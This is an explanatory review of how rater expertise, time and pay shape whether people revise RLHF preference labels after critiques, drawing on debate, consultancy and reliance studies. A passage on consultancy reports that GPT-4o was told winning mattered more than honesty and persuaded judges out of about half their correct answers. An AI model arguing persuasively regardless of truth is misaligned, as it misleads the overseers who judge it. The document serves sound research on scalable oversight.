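# How rater expertise, time and pay affect the revision of preference judgements after critique

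## What does it mean for a rater to revise a preference judgement after a critique?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of which output is better. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two answers. Raters compare the answers, and each choice they make is a preference label. Developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as the raters would. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method relies on comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

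Preference judgements can be hard to make, because an answer may be several pages long or depend on a fact the rater doesn't know. According to a survey by Gehrmann (2025), *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, reward models already outperform raters without expertise in many cases, so only labels of the highest quality improve them further. One way to try to improve labels is to show the rater a critique, a text that argues for or against an answer, and let the rater reconsider. A critique that argues against the rater's current judgement is a counter-argument. It can improve or worsen the label, and which happens may depend on the rater's expertise, time and pay.

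### From a label to a score

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public set of preference labels collected for NVIDIA. More than 6,400 raters took part, and the finished set holds 40,476 pairs of answers. Three to five raters judged each pair independently on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language-model tools. Raters never responded to each other's arguments. The team handled disagreement by keeping the three labels that agreed most closely and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely.

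A reward model learns from such labels through the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because only the gap matters, and equal scores would give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

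Most projects discard the strength of a preference before training, as Lambert notes, and keep only which answer won. A rater who softens "much better" to "slightly better" after reading a critique therefore usually doesn't change the training data, whereas a rater who switches to the other answer does. The label also records only which answer the rater judged better, and both answers may be correct or both wrong. To call a label right or wrong, a project needs a standard independent of the rater, usually a gold label, which is a label that the project treats as correct and scores raters against.

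### Four outcomes

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a child weighing 12 kg may have in one dose. Answer A is warm and clear and recommends 480 mg, while answer B is curt and recommends 180 mg. A rater with no medical training prefers A. The rater then reads in a critique that the usual maximum for a single dose is 15 mg per kilogram, or 180 mg for this child, so answer A recommends more than two and a half times that maximum. The rater must now decide whether to keep or change the preference label.

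In this case the critique is sound and the rater should change their preference. But suppose answer A had recommended 180 mg and answer B an ineffective 60 mg, and the critic had mistaken the maximum single dose for the maximum daily dose. The rater should then keep their original preference. Yet the two situations would look much alike to the rater, because the critique would attack answer A in the same confident tone and with the same arithmetic.

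| First label | Label after the critique | In the dosage example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The rater preferred the overdose, accepts the sound critique and switches to answer B |
| Wrong | Wrong | The rater preferred the overdose and keeps it, perhaps because answer A reads so well |
| Right | Right | The rater preferred the correct dose and sees through the mistaken critique |
| Right | Wrong | The rater preferred the correct dose and the mistaken critique talks the rater out of it |

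When a rater chooses between two answers and ties aren't allowed, changing the label either corrects a mistake or introduces one. We therefore can't tell from the number of changes alone whether the judgements improved. Comparing raters requires two revision rates, one for labels that were initially wrong and one for labels that were initially right.

If a rater never revises a judgement, the critique has no effect on the label. The answer with the overdose remains the preferred one, and the reward model learns to favour fluency over a correct dose. If a rater always defers, the label is simply the critic's and is exactly as accurate as the critic, which can be an improvement. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people from the recruitment platform Prolific check the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right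 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, however, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human labels 71.3%. Complete deference would have raised accuracy on the full set but lowered it on those 280 sentences, where a developer most needs human judgement.

The same experiments show that how far people follow advice depends on what the adviser shows them. On those hard sentences, raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did about 15 percentage points better than unaided raters when the AI was right, and significantly worse when it was wrong. The second effect is called over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did eight points better than unaided raters when the AI was right, and were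 not detectably worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues compared separate groups with and without help and did not observe any individual rater form a judgement and then revise it, so their results are about how far people follow advice, which is closely related to revision.

After a critique, a rater who abandons a correct pairwise preference does as much harm per label as one who keeps a wrong preference. In both cases, training raises the score of the worse answer relative to the better one. The two kinds of error do differ in importance when a judge marks a single answer as correct or incorrect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who study that task in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

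### Where raters meet critiques

An AI model may write the critique. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to point out faults in computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also invented bugs, which could lead a rater to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

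In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers before a judge. Elasky and colleagues used a looser form, in which one model proposes an answer and a second may agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge's labels in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement over the first critique. The judges were AI models working on code and logic puzzles, so the result does not show what human raters do. But the dosage example depends on the same distinction between checking a claim and taking someone's word for it.

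Critiques also come from other raters, though they are often not called critiques. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), three PhD-level raters ranked long research reports separately, then discussed the cases on which they differed and tried to reach a consensus. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%, and the team discarded reports on which the raters still disagreed. In the labelling for *EditScore* (2025), a reward model for image editing, two specialists in generative AI discussed every sample. This is revision of real preference labels, and it is the closest that ordinary practice comes to the question at hand. However, these projects measured agreement, which can rise without the judgements improving, for example when raters yield to their most insistent colleague. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, adds that a uniform group of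 experts may agree closely while amplifying a bias they share.

When raters can't agree, a senior person sometimes decides. This adjudication differs from revision because the label can change without the original rater changing their mind. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators first discussed each disagreement, and if they still disagreed, a senior researcher in the learning sciences chose the final label. In a later stage with three annotators, 152 of 3,600 items had no majority and went to the senior researcher. These labels were for teaching risks, not preferences.

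### Expertise, time and pay as separate conditions

The rater pool from which a project collects its labels may consist of crowdworkers, whom the project recruits through an online platform without testing their knowledge of the subject, or of domain experts, who have training or professional experience in it. A pharmacist reading the dosage critique can check it from memory. A crowdworker with twenty minutes can look up the ceiling, and one who earns a bonus for matching the gold label has a reason to look it up. Expertise, time and pay can each lead to the same corrected label, but any one of them may be insufficient alone. A bonus helps little if the rater has no way to check the critique, as does extra time if the rater has no reason to spend it checking.

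In practice, rater expertise, time and pay tend to vary together. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, hired subject experts at $250 an hour. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) paid five experts an average of $31 an hour, and each comparison of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. If raters like these revised better than hurried crowdworkers on a low flat rate, we couldn't tell whether knowledge, time or pay was responsible. Existing papers offer little help in separating these effects. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in language-technology research and found that papers frequently report raters' expertise but often leave out their training, their pay and how the team settled disagreements.

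Pools of raters also differ before anyone reads a critique. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined 2,885 pairs of answers on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. This result doesn't show whether the type of rater moderates the effect of a critique, meaning whether the two pools would respond differently to the same one.

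A moderator is a condition that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Here the factor is the critique, and its effect is the change in the share of labels that are right. If critiques raised crowdworkers from 70% right to 80% and domain experts from 85% to 87%, expertise would be a moderator because crowdworkers gained ten points and experts only two, not because experts were more accurate throughout. If the same critiques instead lowered experts to 83%, expertise would also reverse the direction of the effect. An experiment can detect these differences only if it measures both groups with and without the critique. Comparing only the final labels can't show whether experts revised well or were more accurate to begin with.

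### Three things that go by the name of expertise

Subject knowledge is the most obvious of them, and narrower than a job title suggests. A cardiologist is a domain expert on most medical answers but may still have to look up a children's dose. Hwang and colleagues separated general competence in computer science from familiarity with the specific topic of a question, and found that depth of expertise affected how people judged the reports.

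Practice at the rating task is different from knowledge of the subject. A rater who has compared two thousand pairs of chatbot answers knows that the guidelines give a dangerous error more weight than a pleasant tone, and has seen persuasive nonsense before. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), candidates had to label 20 practice pairs and match at least 80% of the gold labels before starting paid work. This was meant to align how they read the criteria, not to teach them a subject. Practice alone may improve accuracy considerably. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after it had done more fact-checking, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though less able raters may have dropped out. The quoted evidence that had helped earlier no longer produced a detectable gain on the hard sentences,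 and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. If practice caused these changes, it was a moderator in the sense above.

Confidence in one's own expertise need not track either of these. Knowledge helps a rater tell a sound critique from a false one, whereas confidence makes a rater slower to accept any critique, so it should preserve wrong labels as well as right ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined a related disposition, attitude towards AI, among annotators who checked labels suggested by an AI. Those with a more negative view of AI corrected more of the suggestions, including some that had been right, while those with a favourable view let more errors stand. The sceptics were more accurate overall. More than half of the annotators skipped the attitude survey, and distrust of AI is not the same as trust in oneself, but the pattern shows that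 willingness to overrule advice can vary for reasons other than knowledge.

Recruiters routinely select experts for several qualities at once. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, the organisers chose experts for their education, professional experience and familiarity with language models. If a group selected this way revises its judgements well, or refuses to change them, we can't tell from the label "expert" which of these qualities is responsible.

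### The available evidence

Most of what researchers know about revision comes from other tasks: fact-checking, judging debates, medical diagnosis with an adviser, and peer review, where referees may change their scores after reading the authors' reply. In fact-checking and diagnosis, the experimenter usually knows the right answer and can tell a good revision from a bad one. Findings from these tasks apply best to preference labels that depend on a checkable fact, as the dosage label does, and poorly to choices between two accurate answers that differ in tone or thoroughness, where a critique may change what the rater values without correcting any error.

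Less research has examined preference labels themselves. Liu and colleagues recorded revisions but had no independent measure of correctness, and Jha compared groups of raters who never saw a critique. No known experiment on preference labels varies expertise, time and pay together.

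## How can an appropriate revision be told from a mere change of mind?

A rater who reads a counter-argument may not be able to tell whether it is sound, but can still respond to it sensibly. The right response depends on how sure the rater was beforehand and on how much more often such a critique turns up against wrong labels than against right ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. Let p be the rater's confidence that the first label is right, so that the odds in its favour are p/(1−p). The likelihood ratio of the critique is

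L = P(such a critique | the label is wrong) / P(such a critique | the label is right)

Reading the critique divides the odds by L. The rater should switch if the result is below 1, that is, if

p/(1−p) < L

The rule assumes that there are only two answers and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is roughly true of pairwise preference labels.

Suppose the rater in the dosage example is 80% sure that answer A is better, which is odds of 4, and the critic raises a specific numerical objection against 60% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. L is then 6, which exceeds 4, so the rater should switch. The critique has lowered the odds in favour of the old label to 4/6, a probability of 40%. A rater who was 95% sure, with odds of 19, should keep the label, because the same critique lowers their confidence only to about 76%. If a developer has instructed the critic to object to every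 label, right and wrong labels draw objections equally often, so L is 1 and the mere existence of an objection is no reason to switch.

Expertise affects both sides of the inequality. A pharmacist is likely to start out more confident, and so to need stronger evidence to switch, but can also check the claim about the maximum dose. If 50% of wrong labels and 1% of right ones draw objections that survive such a check, L is 50, and a pharmacist who was 95% confident should still switch. A crowdworker can reach the same L by looking up the dose.

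Following the rule doesn't guarantee a correct label. A rater who switches when the old label has a 40% chance of being right will replace a correct label four times in ten. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They object partly because it counts a mistake as equally serious whether the two answers were almost equally likely to be right or one was much likelier. They compare people instead with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is likelier to be right. People can fall short of this ideal by following the advice too often or too rarely overall, or by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment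 that used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants had followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, which lowered their performance slightly, but following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more.

The rule also needs a meaningful p, but people's confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports an experiment in which 400 crowdworkers answered difficult questions alone and then again after reading advice from a language model. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more when participants had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had correctly followed or rejected it.

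### Two rates

We can judge a rater's revisions only over many labels, because a careless revision can happen to be right and a sensible one can be wrong. The beneficial revision rate, b, is the share of initially wrong labels that become right after the critique. The harmful revision rate, h, is the share of initially right labels that become wrong. Ideally b is 1 and h is 0. The two rates are equal for a rater who switches at random, and also for one who gives in to every objection, if the critic objects to right and wrong labels equally often. Neither rate applies when the choice between two answers is only a matter of taste.

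*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines a closely related pair of measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person adopted the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. Both measures exclude cases in which the advice agreed with the first answer, because nobody can tell whether a person who then keeps their answer relied on the advice or on themselves.

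If there are two possible answers and the critic argues against every label, b equals relative AI reliance and h equals 1 minus relative self-reliance. The measures differ when the critic objects to only some of the labels. The labels without objections still count in the denominators of b and h, which lowers both rates even if the rater handles each objection just as well.

### Why counting changes is not enough

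Two simpler measures are common. The switch fraction is the share of judgements that people change to match the advice. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is the distance a person moved their estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as descriptions of how far people rely on advice, and separates them from the harder question of whether people should have relied on it.

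The switch fraction does not show whether a rater's changes were improvements. Suppose two raters each label 100 pairs, get 70 right, and change 20 labels after reading critiques. One corrects 18 mistakes and spoils two correct labels, finishing with 86 right. The other corrects three and spoils 17, finishing with 56. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point about the share of advice that people follow. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

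The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards advice, but not whether the move makes their answer more accurate. A person who first guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, is advised that it holds 800 and settles on 700 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, whether the jar holds 500 beans or 900. Researchers must also decide how large a shift counts as reliance. When Bo and colleagues counted almost any movement towards the advice, 79.7% of responses in their bean-counting task qualified. When they required almost complete adoption, 32.7% did. Researchers would have to make the same choice about a rater who softens "much better" to "slightly better".

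Final accuracy is more informative but doesn't show how a rater reached it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and specifications. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, so participants couldn't use agreement to judge whether it was correct. They still followed its advice more when they saw agreement. When an adviser is right three times in four, following it indiscriminately like this can raise accuracy, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy could mistake the increase for better judgement.

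*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that aimed to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported switch fractions, and ten used relative AI reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowdworkers, so the better measures have rarely been used with domain experts.

### How a discriminating pool can lose accuracy

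Let a₀ be the initial accuracy of a pool of raters and a₁ its accuracy after the critiques. The labels that are right at the end are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got corrected:

a₁ = a₀(1 − h) + (1 − a₀)b

Subtracting a₀ from both sides gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a₀)b − a₀h. Critiques therefore improve the labels only if

b/h > a₀/(1 − a₀)

The right-hand side is the odds that an initial label is correct, based on the pool's accuracy. The switching rule uses the same odds, but bases them on the rater's confidence. When a pool is more accurate at the start, revision can spoil more correct labels and fix fewer wrong ones.

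Two hypothetical pools of raters, one of domain experts and one of crowdworkers, each label 1,000 pairs and receive a counter-argument on every one. The experts start at 90% accuracy and the crowdworkers at 65%. Both pools have b = 0.70, but h is 0.10 for the experts and 0.20 for the crowdworkers.

| | Domain experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 900 | 650 |
| Wrong labels corrected | 70 of 100 | 245 of 350 |
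| Right labels spoiled | 90 of 900 | 130 of 650 |
| Right after the critiques | 880 | 765 |
| b/h | 7 | 3.5 |
| b/h needed to break even | 9 | 1.86 |

The experts are better than the crowdworkers at telling good critiques from bad ones. They accept the same share of sound objections and half the share of unsound ones. Yet the critiques lower the experts' accuracy from 90% to 88% and raise the crowdworkers' from 65% to 76.5%. The experts' labels are still more accurate, so this is not a reason to replace them. But it means that a critique procedure can raise accuracy in one pool and lower it in another that judges critiques better.

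The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates the break-even condition with real data. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. In the control group, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which gives a ratio of about 1.05. This group started at 55.5% accuracy, so it needed a ratio of about 1.25 to break even, and its accuracy fell to 53.9%. A second group, which also saw which words had influenced the AI, needed a ratio of 1.17 and reached about 1.27. Its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. Neither group's accuracy changed significantly, but the two changes differed significantly from each other.

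A low starting point makes the condition easy to meet. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study got only 36% of the LSAT questions right unaided, so they needed a ratio of roughly 0.56. Those who saw plain advice achieved 1.17, barely better than following good and bad advice alike. (The measure differs slightly from b/h because it also counts a move from one wrong option to another as a failure.) Accuracy across all the experimental conditions nevertheless rose to 46.1%.

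The invented experts' problem is that they switch too readily. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) separate this readiness from the ability to discriminate by using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. When advice contradicts people's own judgement, H is the rate at which they adopt it if it is correct, and F is the rate at which they adopt it if it is wrong. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and reluctance to switch is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The experts have a d′ of about 1.8 and the crowdworkers about 1.4. Under the switching rule, a rater who is right nine times in ten should give way only when L exceeds 9. If the experts kept the same d′ but applied that stricter standard, they would correct only about 38% of their errors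 but change fewer than 2% of their right labels to wrong ones, and about 92% of their final labels would be right.

Real people discriminate far less well than either invented pool. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases, and kept their own correct answer when given wrong advice in 80%. These averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a marked reluctance to switch. The researchers also grouped people by their unaided accuracy and found no systematic differences in discrimination or reluctance between the best and the worst. High performers within one study aren't the same as domain experts, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who judge well also revise well.

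The quality of the critic matters as much as the skill of the rater. If q is the critic's accuracy and raters never abandon a label that the critic supports, the formula used by Berger and colleagues becomes b = qH and h = (1 − q)F. Suppose the invented experts have a critic that is right nine times in ten, objects only when it disagrees with them, and makes mistakes unrelated to theirs. It objects to 90 of their 100 wrong labels but only 90 of their 900 right ones. The experts revise as before, with H = 0.70 and F = 0.10, but now 95.4% of their final labels are right. A harmful revision rate from one study therefore can't be applied to another without knowing how often the critic was wrong and which labels it objected to.

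### Traps in designing the experiment

An experiment in which nearly all the critiques are right can't show whether raters can tell right critiques from wrong ones, because raters who accept every critique will score best. It also includes too few wrong critiques to estimate how often they lead raters to abandon right labels. Suppose 5% of critiques are wrong across 1,000 pairs and raters start at 70% accuracy. Only about 35 right labels will then receive wrong critiques, and if the true rate of abandoning them is 20%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 7% and 33%. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this by choosing examples on which an AI with 86% accuracy was right exactly half the time. Bo and colleagues also showed right and wrong advice equally often. However, final accuracy in such an experiment doesn't predict accuracy in practice, where the critic may be right far more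 often.

If a study doesn't ask for a judgement before the critique, researchers can still compare raters who saw critiques with raters who didn't, as Jain and colleagues did in their fact-checking experiments. But they can't tell from the difference in accuracy how often raters corrected errors and how often they changed right labels to wrong ones. If both groups are 70% accurate, perhaps no rater changed any label. Or perhaps the raters who saw critiques corrected 70% of their errors and changed 30% of their right labels to wrong ones, which also leaves accuracy at 70%. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a judgement before the advice.

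Bo and colleagues point out, though, that asking first is itself an intervention, because committing to an answer makes people think harder than they otherwise might. They also paid bonuses for correct answers both before and after the advice, and note that participants may have hedged by changing their answer to be surer of earning at least one bonus. Paying for only one of the two answers, picked at random afterwards, would remove that incentive.

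Pools that differ in initial accuracy are hard to compare even with good measures. A hundred labels from the invented expert pool contain only ten errors from which to estimate b, while a hundred from the crowdworkers contain 35. The experts' errors are also probably on harder questions, since they got the easy ones right. A lower b among experts could therefore be due to the difficulty of those questions rather than how the experts read critiques. Giving experts harder questions would make the starting accuracies similar, but the pools would then be judging different material. It is safer to give everyone the same pairs and also compare the pools on pairs that both got wrong at first.

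Some first labels are slips or guesses, and a second judgement tends to correct these even without a critique. Suppose a rater has an 80% chance of picking the right answer each time they look at a pair, regardless of what they picked before. If they judge twice with no critique, they will correct 80% of their wrong labels and reverse 20% of their right ones. The beneficial rate looks excellent, but the ratio of the two rates, b/h, is 4, which is exactly the break-even value, so accuracy hasn't changed. Real raters repeat their earlier choices more often than this, so the effect is smaller, but it always inflates both rates. The same regression to the mean makes raters selected for having the worst scores seem to improve, because part of a very bad score is usually bad luck. A control group that judges twice with no critique in between shows how much change to expect without one.

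Raters also try to work out what the experimenter wants. Someone who receives an objection and a button marked "revise" may take them as a hint to switch, which raises both b and h. Others may guess that the study is about gullibility and refuse to switch. Bo and colleagues suspected that some of their participants had become more cautious for this reason. Experimenters can weaken the hint by including critiques that support the rater's label and by telling all raters beforehand that some critiques are wrong.

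A large set of judgements may come from only a few people. One colonoscopy dataset used by Berger and colleagues contains 5,040 judgements from ten experts and 5,544 from eleven non-experts. A stubborn rater is stubborn on item after item, so a fiftieth judgement from the same person adds much less information than a first judgement from someone new. If 20 raters each judge 50 pairs and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is only 0.1, the 1,000 judgements estimate the pool's average about as precisely as 170 independent ones would. Mixed-effects models account for this by giving each rater, and ideally each item, its own baseline. Jain and colleagues used such a model with a separate baseline for each conversation from which they had drawn sentences.

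### Testing whether a condition is a moderator

To show that expertise, time or pay moderates the effect of critiques, researchers must test whether the effect differs between groups or conditions. Suppose critiques raise crowdworkers' accuracy by 8 points and experts' by 4, each with a standard error of 3. The crowdworkers' gain is statistically significant and the experts' is not, but the difference between the gains is only 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.2. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so these results don't show that critiques help only crowdworkers.

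This mistake is common. In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) examined 513 articles from leading journals and found 157 in which it could have been made. It appeared in 79 of them, and the difference was tested properly in the other 78.

The proper test is for an interaction. In a regression this is the coefficient β₃ in

log-odds(label is right) = β₀ + β₁·expert + β₂·critique + β₃·(expert × critique)

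where "expert" and "critique" are each 1 or 0. If β₃ is zero, critiques multiply the odds of a right label by the same factor in both pools. Accuracy alone can hide offsetting changes, so a study of revision should also test whether b differs between the pools and whether h does. Such tests need many raters. With equal groups, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

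The result of even a sound test can depend on the choice of scale. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that some interactions appear or disappear when the scale changes, particularly with yes-or-no outcomes and with scores near the top or bottom of their range. Suppose critiques take crowdworkers from 65% to 76.5% and experts from 90% to 94%. In percentage points, the crowdworkers gain nearly three times as much. In odds, both groups improve by a factor of about 1.75, so the interaction disappears. Percentage points are the natural scale for a developer who wants to know how many bad labels a critique will remove from the training data. A psychologist asking whether experts respond differently to argument has more reason to look at the odds, or better still at b and h themselves.

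## How do crowdworkers revise when they read counter-arguments?

Before language models could write usable critiques, crowdworkers argued with one another about labels. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure for questions that most workers get wrong, where a majority vote gives the wrong answer. A worker answers a question and justifies the answer in writing. Another worker who gave the opposite answer reads that justification as a counter-argument and reconsiders. In principle, one dissenter with a good reason can correct everyone else. In the first experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did a difficult language-labelling task, and argument raised individual accuracy by 20%.

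The reader of such a counter-argument can't reply to it, and its writer doesn't know what mistake the reader made. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, therefore put pairs of workers who disagreed into a live chat. The workers judged whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place, under rules that are easy to misapply. For example, a national official counts as living in the country, but a city official doesn't count as living in the city. Individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among workers who chatted and by 6.8 points among those who followed the one-shot MicroTalk procedure, a significant difference.

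The question had two possible answers and the partners disagreed, so exactly one of them was right when the chat began. The rise in accuracy means that the partner with the right answer prevailed more often. If the more stubborn or eloquent partner had prevailed regardless of who was right, workers would have lost about as many right answers as they gained. We can't work out b and h from this rise, though.

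Chen and colleagues admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks with a 95% acceptance rate. Applicants then completed training that included a six-question quiz, which they could attempt twice, and had to answer three more gold-label questions correctly. They also practised picking the best justification from a list. In earlier pilots with minimal training, many discussions had failed because one or both partners didn't understand the instructions. The team had also tried a filter from MicroTalk that keeps only workers whose written justifications score as complex on a readability formula, but it had little effect and shrank the pool of workers.

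Workers earned roughly $7 an hour. They received $1.00 for passing the training, 5 cents for an answer, 5 cents for a justification, and then either 50 cents for a discussion or 5 cents for a one-shot reconsideration, whether or not they were right. A discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average, much of it spent waiting for the partner to type, while a reconsideration took 14 seconds. The two procedures therefore differed in time and pay as well as in the form of the argument. The sample was also small, with 38 workers in the discussions and 12 in the one-shot condition.

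In a second task, a word puzzle with seven to ten candidate answers, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. In this task, workers did earn more for right answers, including 25 cents for holding the right one when a discussion ended. The task had no comparison group. This kind of puzzle also probably makes discussion look more effective than it usually is, because people can recognise the solution once somebody explains it.

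Chen and colleagues read the transcripts of the first task and attributed 79% of changed answers to a persuasive argument and 18% to a worker learning a rule of the task. Preference labelling also has rules, and workers could correct each other's reading of them in the same way. The researchers recommend argument for the hardest items but doubt that it is worth its cost for ordinary training data, where a project may do better to buy a larger number of noisy labels.

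### One adviser arguing one side

With an AI adviser, crowdworkers don't have to wait for a partner, but the AI may argue for the wrong answer as fluently as for the right one. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer before a judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared consultancy with debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that scientific papers had settled, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

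The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, at about $16 an hour, and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge marked a claim true or false, stated a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of argument with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. Judges could question GPT-4o but saw only its arguments and citations, not the sources. The researchers had told GPT-4o in its prompt that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. A session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers kept 448 sessions of each format.

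The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. In 223 sessions it opposed the judge's first answer, putting the judge in the position of a rater who reads a counter-argument. The judges had been wrong in 83 of these sessions and corrected themselves in 74.7% of them. They had been right in the other 140 and switched to the wrong answer in 50.7%. The ratio of these two rates, b/h, was 1.47, but judges who start at 62.8% accuracy need 1.69 to break even. Their accuracy fell to 58.7%, so they would have done better to keep all their first answers.

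These judges changed their answers far more often than the people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, who adopted advice that contradicted their own view in 34% of cases when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The judges were only slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, with a d′ of about 0.65 against 0.4. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but three rounds of tailored argument seem to change people's answers much more than a recommendation alone does, and most of the extra changes seem to have little to do with who is right.

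Some judges changed their answers even when the consultant agreed with them. They dropped 10.4% of the right answers it had supported and 18.9% of the wrong ones. A few of these judges may have noticed that the consultant's defence of their answer was weak, and others were probably unsure and answered differently the second time. Without a group that judged twice and read nothing in between, we can't tell how many changed for each reason.

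Prior belief may moderate the effect of a one-sided critique, but Rahman and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish this. Mainstream judges and sceptical judges, who distrust official sources, accepted a chatbot consultant's correct objections about equally often, in 77.5% and 72.1% of cases. But when the consultant opposed their right answers, mainstream judges abandoned 60.5% of them and sceptics only 39.1%. As a result, objections lowered accuracy among mainstream judges from 65.5% to 52.6% and raised it among sceptics from 59.8% to 65.4%. However, each group had only 34 people, who judged several claims each, and the difference in final accuracy was not significant (p = 0.11) in a mixed-effects model of all the consultancy sessions that allowed for this.

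### Two advisers arguing opposite sides

Debate raised the accuracy of the same kinds of judges from 63.2% to 70.1%, with sceptics and mainstream judges each gaining about seven percentage points. Across all consultancy sessions, including those in which the consultant agreed with the judge, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

A second experiment reached a similar result with unfamiliar topics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed the answers of 507 people from Prolific across five conditions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a single debate or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. Anthropic's Claude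 Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, and wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources without having specialists check them.

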